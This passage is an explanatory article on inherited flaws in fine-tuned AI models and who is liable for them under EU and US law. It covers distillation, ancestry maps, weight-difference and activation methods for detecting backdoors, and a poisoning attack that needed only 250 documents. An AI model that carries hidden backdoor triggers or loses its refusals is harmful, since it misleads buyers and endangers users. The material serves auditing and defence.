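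The agencies allege that abilities were copied, which is not evidence that the resulting models contain backdoors. The House chairmen infer a different danger, that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, since a student model has little chance to learn refusals from its teacher if its training data includes none of the teacher's refusals. But the student's developer can add its own safety training. Zhipu, which the agencies also accuse under the name Z.AI, released a model that refused about 95% of test requests until someone tampered with it.

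The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make copying less worthwhile. A model trained on those answers could learn the errors, and if an American firm later fine-tuned that model, its version could inherit them.

Hong and colleagues developed model maps partly to record such indirect links. A map is a graph of everything that influenced a finished model, including other models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and online AI services. It distinguishes 13 kinds of dependency. One is copying weights, but a model can also generate, label or filter another model's training data, or rate the answers that the other model learns from.

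Together, the maps for all 15 model families contain 1,161 separate items. The map of the OLMo 3 family has 681 items and 1,357 dependencies, probably partly because its developers published so much about their work. A secretive company's model could have a much smaller map even if its ancestry were no simpler.

Training text can pass on flaws as well as skills. Hong and colleagues found an example in the technical report for Anthropic's Claude 4. An early version of that model had accidentally trained on false statements made up by Claude 3, and later repeated them. A link on an ancestry map means only that a flaw could have been passed on, and somebody has to test the finished model to find out whether it was.

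Some products also depend on other models after release. If a product sends difficult requests to another company's model, that company can change how the product behaves without altering the weights the buyer tested.

### What bills of materials, signatures and model cards certify

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that went into a product. Hong and colleagues describe it as tracking direct dependencies, so Composer 2's list would have included Kimi K2.5 but not necessarily the models whose output helped train Kimi. Buyers also have to trust whoever wrote the list. An ancestry test on the weights could check the entry for a base model, but it could not confirm most cases where one model was trained on another's output.

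A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the weights and signs it with a private key. A user recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the parent's signature isn't valid for a fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuner has to sign the new file.

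The maker's signature on a model lets users detect a swapped or corrupted download. It isn't evidence that the model behaves well, because a backdoored model signed by its maker also passes the check.

A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model, what it is for and where it performs badly. The test results apply only to the weights the developer tested. If a fine-tuner copies the base model's safety scores onto the derived model's card, a reader may think they were measured on the derived model.

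These documents also help only if people use them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged. The models appeared in more than 5,000 code repositories and more than 1,200 deployed applications, and had 419 fine-tuned derivatives. The researchers found no sign, in the common patterns of code that loaded or used the models, that developers had verified where a model came from.

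Many of these flaws are in a model's files or architecture rather than in what it has learned. Some file formats, for example, can run malicious code as soon as a program loads the model. One flagged classifier had 24 fine-tuned descendants, some of which inherited its unsafe format. Saving the weights in a safer format removes that problem but leaves any learned backdoor in place, so a clean file scan doesn't replace behavioural tests.

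### Comparing a model with its base

A known base model helps testers most when they have its weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and look for the strongest patterns in the difference. For one layer, the calculation is

**ΔW = W_derived − W_base = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ**

Each term in the sum describes one part of what fine-tuning changed. The vector vᵢ is the activity pattern that the change responds to, uᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output, and σᵢ is its strength. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the strongest terms and found that they correspond to newly learned behaviours. With a LoRA adapter of the size described in the opening section, each layer has at most 16 terms to examine, compared with as many as 4,096 after full fine-tuning.

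While the model runs, a monitor can measure how closely its activations h line up with one of these directions:

**similarity = (h · u) ÷ (‖h‖‖u‖)**

An unusual value suggests that an input has activated something the model learned in fine-tuning. The tester doesn't need the training data or an example of the trigger, which is a big advantage over methods that search for triggers. In models that went through unlearning, the technique detected questions about the removed topics with up to 95.42% accuracy. Zhong and Raghunathan also recovered some of the "unlearned" information by steering a model along these directions, which is further evidence that unlearning often only suppresses knowledge.

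They also used the method to audit commercial models before use. It showed that developers had focused some models on mathematical problems and others on emoji or on writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A buyer might learn from such an audit that a model described as medical had also been trained on something quite different.

The method can reveal only what changed, so it is good for finding flaws that the fine-tuner introduced but bad for finding inherited ones. If Kimi K2.5 had a backdoor and Cursor's training left it untouched, subtracting Kimi's weights from Composer 2's would cancel it out. A tester who suspects the parent model could compare it with an earlier version, such as the one from before post-training, but would miss a backdoor planted in pretraining because both versions would contain it.

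Another approach, the Activation Difference Lens developed by Minder and others, compares activations instead of weights. It gives the base and fine-tuned models the same generic text, averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens, and translates that difference into words that hint at what the fine-tuning was about. Minder and others tested it on models fine-tuned narrowly, for example to implant false facts, but not on backdoors that need a trigger.

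It is unclear which approach finds backdoors better. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers had never compared the two and had tested them on different tasks. They tested Zhong and Raghunathan's method on flagging individual inputs at a fixed rate of false alarms, and the activation method on helping an AI agent describe what a whole model had learned. Flagging inputs can stop an attack in progress, but only a description of the whole model could warn a buyer before anyone uses the trigger.

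Even without the weights, testers can give a base model and its derived model the same prompts and compare the answers. Suppose the base model answers 10 of 330 harmful requests and the derived model answers 24, having newly answered 18 and newly refused four. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about four times in 1,000. Testers can also read the 18 requests to see what kinds of harmful request the derived model now answers, for example whether most of them concern fraud.

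### Which tests to repeat after fine-tuning

| Property | What the base model's results can contribute | Test to run on the derived model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A score to compare with, but little reassurance | The same harmful requests, scored by category, after every change to the weights |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | A list of prompts that are likely to transfer | Those prompts, plus a new search |
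| Backdoors | Known triggers, and weights to compare with | Known triggers in several positions, and a comparison of weights or activations; a clean result does not prove that there is no backdoor |
| Removed knowledge | The topics that the developer tried to remove | Questions on those topics, before and after a short relearning test with held-out facts |
| Memorized text | Passages that the base model or its own parent reproduces | Extraction with short and long contexts, even if the base model recited nothing |
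| Political refusals and slant | The topics on which the base model refuses or slants its answers | The same questions, at the numerical precision used in the product |
| Insecure code on sensitive topics | Prompts that produced insecure code in the base model | The same coding tasks with and without the sensitive words |
| Watermark | The detection rate before fine-tuning | Detection on the kind of text that the derived model will write |
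| Unsafe files | Warnings about the base model's file format | A scan of the new files and a check of the fine-tuner's signature |

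## Who answers for a defect that was inherited?

If a fine-tuned model harms someone, the fault may lie with the developer of the base model, the company that fine-tuned it, or both. European law has rules for each, but most are new and largely untested. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have divided the blame for an injury between a base developer and a fine-tuner.

### What each party could foresee, test and prevent

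Who can fairly be blamed for a defect depends on how it arose. A backdoor can pass intact from the base model to the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning can also remove a safeguard the base model had, or bring back something its developer had only suppressed, such as the text of a novel.

The base developer is best placed to prevent an inherited backdoor, because it chooses the training data. It could still miss one, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant one. A fine-tuner who doesn't know the trigger has little chance of finding the backdoor. But the fine-tuner can check whether anyone has reported a flaw in the base model, and can limit the damage by denying a coding agent access to credentials it doesn't need.

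Fine-tuners have much more control over whether a model loses its refusals. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a company can hardly call the loss unforeseeable. Testing for it takes a few hundred prompts, and replaying stored safety examples during fine-tuning prevented nearly all the damage in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. The developer of an open-weight model can foresee that some fine-tuned versions will lose their refusals but can't prevent it. But if customers fine-tune through the developer's online service, the developer keeps the weights and can test every fine-tuned model.

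When a suppressed property returns, the fine-tuner may not have known to check for it. The base developer knows what it tried to remove, and a relearning test before release would show whether it is likely to come back. Fine-tuners can reasonably be expected to retest the removed topics if the developer publishes a list of them, but they are much harder to blame if it doesn't.

A court could often tell these cases apart if somebody has kept the exact base weights. If the base model also responds to the trigger, the backdoor was inherited. If the base model refuses a request that the derived model answers, fine-tuning probably removed the refusal. It is harder to prove that a property returned during fine-tuning, because the base model behaves well in an ordinary test in that case too. An expert might have to fine-tune the base model again on data without the property and see whether it reappears.

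### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model takes on these duties.

The European Commission (2025) gave its answer in guidelines published in July 2025. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the large-scale danger that the Act associates with the most capable models. As an indication of such a change, the guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

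**compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model**

A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't, so the modifier still needs to know how the law classifies that model.

The Commission expects a modification this large to change the model's properties and to use a lot of new data. For models with systemic risk, it also argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a modification would change the risk.

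Even above the threshold, an ordinary modifier has narrow duties as the new provider. It documents only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. An inherited backdoor or a memorized novel could therefore fall outside everything it has to write down. The duties are broader if the base model has systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the systemic risks it presents, which could reveal inherited flaws.

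The base developer may not have documented much. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation or information for downstream companies, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Some open-weight models don't qualify for this exemption. For example, a licence that forbids commercial use isn't open-source under the guidelines.

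The one-third rule has not changed since 2025. The European Commission repeats it in its current FAQ, adding that few modifications now meet it and that the approach may change. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it relies first on technical discussions with companies.

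### Composer 2 and the limits of counting compute

If the base model accounts for a share b of the combined compute, the modification used (1 − b) ÷ b times as much compute as the original. A modifier therefore crosses the one-third threshold when the base's share falls below three quarters. Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute for Cursor's coding model Composer 2 came from the base, so the modification used about 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 times as much compute as the original, which is about nine times the threshold.

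But Robinson was talking about pretraining, and the guidelines count all training compute. Counting Cursor's reinforcement learning would raise the ratio, while counting Moonshot's post-training of Kimi K2.5 would lower it. Composer 2 probably exceeds the threshold either way, because the margin is wide.

Cursor could still argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that a model with enough compute may, in exceptional cases, fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality. The Decoder reported that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg the model "won't be able to write poems". But Composer 2 started from a general-purpose model, and a claim that it has lost those wider abilities would need testing. No court has decided whether a specialised model built from a general-purpose one still counts as general-purpose.

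Compute is a poor measure of what fine-tuning does to inherited properties. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo most of a Llama model's refusals. If each example was 200 tokens long, five passes through the set came to 100,000 tokens. Meta pretrained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, and compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The fine-tuning would therefore have used about one 150-millionth of the original compute, and the threshold of one third is 50 million times higher than that.

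The measure can also fail in the other direction. Turning Llama 2 into Llemma took slightly more than a third as many tokens as training Llama 2, yet Llemma's ancestry was still visible in its weights.

The guidelines could in principle cover a small modification with a large effect, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute is not the only criterion. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that trained a model on 100 examples would reasonably conclude from this that it has none of a provider's duties.

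Orrick points out that the guidelines also leave it unclear whether several smaller modifications by the same company are added together. If they aren't, a company could make four modifications of 20% each, 80% in total, without crossing the threshold.

When a developer trains a model on another model's private output, it must count the compute used to generate that output, but not the compute used to train the other model. A very powerful teacher may therefore add little to a distilled model's compute total.

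The threshold has advantages, since companies can often calculate compute before they start, and a rule that covered every light fine-tune would impose paperwork on many thousands of hobbyists and small firms. It could work reasonably well for deciding who should document a large new training run, but a rule tied to any change in the weights would make much more sense for deciding who should retest refusals.

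### High-risk uses

A fine-tuner can also acquire duties because of what a product is for. The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that connects a general-purpose system to a recruiting tool and uses it to rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any of the model's weights.

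If a system is already high-risk, a "substantial modification" can make the modifier its new provider. This depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated the change, so a provider that describes its plans broadly can leave room for later updates. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare the change against. Schnurr finds it uncertain whether a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring system with a newer one would be making a substantial modification.

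In his hospital example, one system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second may then perform worse because its developers tested it on the old scores. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The high-risk rules don't take effect until late 2027 or 2028, and in June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidance on these questions.

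### Product liability

The AI Act mostly regulates what companies do before harm occurs. Compensation depends on other laws, including the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which member states must apply by 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

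Only some inherited defects could lead to a claim under European Union law, which allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. Pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't qualify by themselves. An AI medical assistant that recommends a fatal dose could therefore create liability. A backdoor that sends a company's credentials to a thief probably would not, because only natural persons can claim.

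It is less clear whether a bare file of weights counts as a product, and no court has ruled on this. The Directive covers software and AI systems but excludes information and "the mere source code of software". Under the AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. But weights determine what a running program does, so they look more like a component than like information such as an e-book.

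A company that sells a fine-tuned model under its own name is a manufacturer, regardless of how much of the compute it contributed. The base developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition* also includes anyone who "substantially modifies a product outside of the manufacturer's control" among those who can be liable. When several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover a share from the others.

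Two defences in Article 11 of the Directive matter particularly for derived models. A component maker can escape liability if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains the component. A base developer could use this defence if someone else's fine-tuning removed the base model's refusals. A person who modifies a product can escape liability if the defect relates to a part that the modification didn't affect. This defence might help a fine-tuner whose base model had a backdoor.

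The second defence is easier to apply to a car than to a neural network. Full fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so arguably no part is unaffected. A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights untouched but can change how the whole model behaves. A sensible court might instead ask whether the base model's behaviour had the same defect. Even then, the defence may not help a company that sells the model as its own product, because that company is liable as an ordinary manufacturer. No court has decided how this defence applies to model weights.

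Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by warning of everything that might go wrong. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A base developer's notice that fine-tuning may weaken refusals might therefore be useful evidence without settling whether the developer is liable.

#### Free models and control after release

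The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a hobbyist uploads a flawed model and a company builds it into a product, the company can be liable for the flaw, but the hobbyist can't.

Large companies also release weights for free, often partly to attract customers to their paid services. The Directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, but it generally doesn't treat publication in an open repository as commercial by itself. A claimant could argue that Alibaba's release of Qwen supports its cloud business, and Alibaba could reply that it charges nothing for the weights. No court has decided the question.

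The base developer's responsibility may also depend on how long it controls the model. A product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates, which is clearly the case for an online model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't force anyone to install it, so its control over existing copies is doubtful.

#### National laws

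The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't apply directly, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline for writing it into national law may have to rely on older law for a while. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), updated in August 2026, reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted implementing laws, and that Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

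The national laws also differ on a defence that could decide a backdoor case. Countries may let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Nine of the surveyed countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, keep this defence, but Finland's bill does not. A developer whose model contained an undetectable backdoor might therefore avoid liability in Germany but not in Finland.

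Freeman and colleagues explain that a court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulties in proving it and shows that it is likely. This could matter a great deal for a backdoor, since a victim is unlikely to know the trigger.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If a company fine-tuned a 2025 base model and sold the result in 2027, the new law would cover that product. The base model's developer could argue that its component still falls under the old law, a question no court has decided.

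For harms outside the Directive, such as financial loss, victims must use national rules on fault or contract. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discuss the resulting gaps, including how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

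### Do weights contain copies?

Copyright raises a different problem for someone who redistributes a derived model. If the weights contain a copy of a song, anyone who copies the weights may also be copying the song. Two courts disagreed on this within a week in November 2025.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that their presence in the weights was itself a reproduction. It rejected OpenAI's reliance on the text and data mining exception, which permits copying works to analyse them but, in the court's view, does not cover lasting storage in a model.

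In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one, because they didn't store Getty's photographs.

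The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had evidence of a language model reproducing particular texts, while the London court found that an image model did not store the works at issue. The courts also applied different legal provisions. Some models memorize far more of their training data than others, so a court could find that one model contains copies and another doesn't, even if both were trained on copyrighted works.

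On the Munich view, a company that fine-tunes a model and uploads the result could infringe copyright with every copy of the weights, even if it never saw the lyrics and its customers never ask for them, so it would want to know which passages the base model can reproduce. On the London view, distributing the weights would be much safer, although output that reproduces a protected text or picture could still be a separate infringement.

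OpenAI could appeal the Munich judgment when it was issued, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy. Anyone relying on either ruling needs to check whether a higher court has since changed it.

Neither court had to rule on a model that doesn't recite a text but could after further training. Ma and colleagues' instruction-tuned Llama model was like this with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. If storing the text is enough to count as copying, the model contained a copy even while it didn't recite the book. If a copy must be reasonably easy to retrieve, the fine-tuner may have created the infringement by making the text accessible again.

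### Personal data from an unlawful source

A base model may also contain personal data that its developer had no right to use. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a developer can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident through ordinary questions, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

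If the model still contains personal data and another company deploys it, the Board expects that company to assess whether the developer trained it lawfully. The company should consider where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. How thorough the assessment needs to be depends on the risks to the people concerned. A small firm that builds an internal search tool might reasonably do less than a hospital chain that builds an assistant for patients.

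If the developer trained the model unlawfully but made it truly anonymous before deployment, the original violation should not affect its later use. Data protection law still applies to any new personal data that the deploying company collects, including records it uses for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can restore access to memorized text, which complicates the question of whether a model is anonymous. Even if a test finds no names or addresses in a base model, models fine-tuned from it may still reveal them. The Board's standard of "means reasonably likely" could well include fine-tuning for an open-weight model, since many people do it and it costs little. The Opinion is guidance for authorities, and no court has decided whether an authority must test for data that only further training would reveal.

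Authorities can order a developer to correct its training data or, in serious cases, to erase a model. It is unclear how such an order would affect the thousands of fine-tuned copies that others might already hold. Each company that still uses a copy to process personal data would probably have to answer for that use.

### Negligence and defective products in the United States

American courts would rely mainly on state law, which varies. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Some courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test known as the Hand formula:

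**a failure to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L**

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that retesting refusals costs $1,000 and would prevent a 0.1% chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $5,000, so skipping the test would be careless. The calculation is harder for a backdoor, because no known test reliably finds one, so it's hard to predict how much testing would reduce P.

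Claimants can also sue under product liability law. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of the law that many state courts consult, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A base model with a backdoor fits the first rule fairly well. A developer that only publishes weights probably doesn't participate enough to meet the second, but one that helps a customer fine-tune them might.

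New York's older cases about factory machines are unusually close analogies for refusals lost in fine-tuning. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in a machine's safety gate, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible because the employer's substantial modification had made a safe product defective. Likewise, a base developer might not be responsible for refusals that someone else's fine-tuning removed.

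New York recognises an exception if the manufacturer deliberately designed the product to work without the safety feature. Someone injured by a derived model could argue that this exception applies because open-weight developers invite people to retrain their models and know that refusals often don't survive. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the same court said that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of removing a safety feature, even when it isn't liable for the design. Unlike the employer who cut the gate, a fine-tuner may not realise that the safeguard has gone, which makes a warning more useful. No court has decided whether these principles apply to model weights.

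The best-known recent case on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. After her teenage son's suicide, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot and Google, which she alleged had contributed to the underlying technology. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed, including a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The court decided only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never established what a component maker has to do.

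When several parties are at fault, many states let a jury divide responsibility by percentage. If a jury assigned 30% of a $1 million loss to the base developer and 70% to the fine-tuner, in some states the victim could collect only $700,000 from the fine-tuner. The rest would have to come from the base developer, which could be difficult if that developer is foreign. Other states would let the victim collect the full amount from either party in at least some cases.

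### What licences disclaim

Many open-weight models are released under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which offer the material "as is" and disclaim warranties and, as far as the law allows, liability for damages. A fine-tuner who accepts such terms will usually struggle to recover losses from the base developer if the model is defective. A paid contract can allocate the risk differently, for example by requiring the supplier to cover certain legal claims.

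A licence generally can't take away the rights of an injured person who never agreed to it. The EU Directive goes further and prohibits contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. But companies can still agree by contract who finally pays. The Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a very small software supplier for a defective component. Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak bills leave out this rule, and the German government considers it unnecessary because existing contract law already allows such agreements.

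Licences can also restrict what fine-tuners do, but Hong and colleagues point out that later users may violate those restrictions, perhaps without knowing they exist. A ban on dangerous uses might help a base developer show that it took some care. But the ban wouldn't restore the model's refusals if fine-tuning had removed them, and it could be a weak defence if the developer knew that users routinely ignored it.
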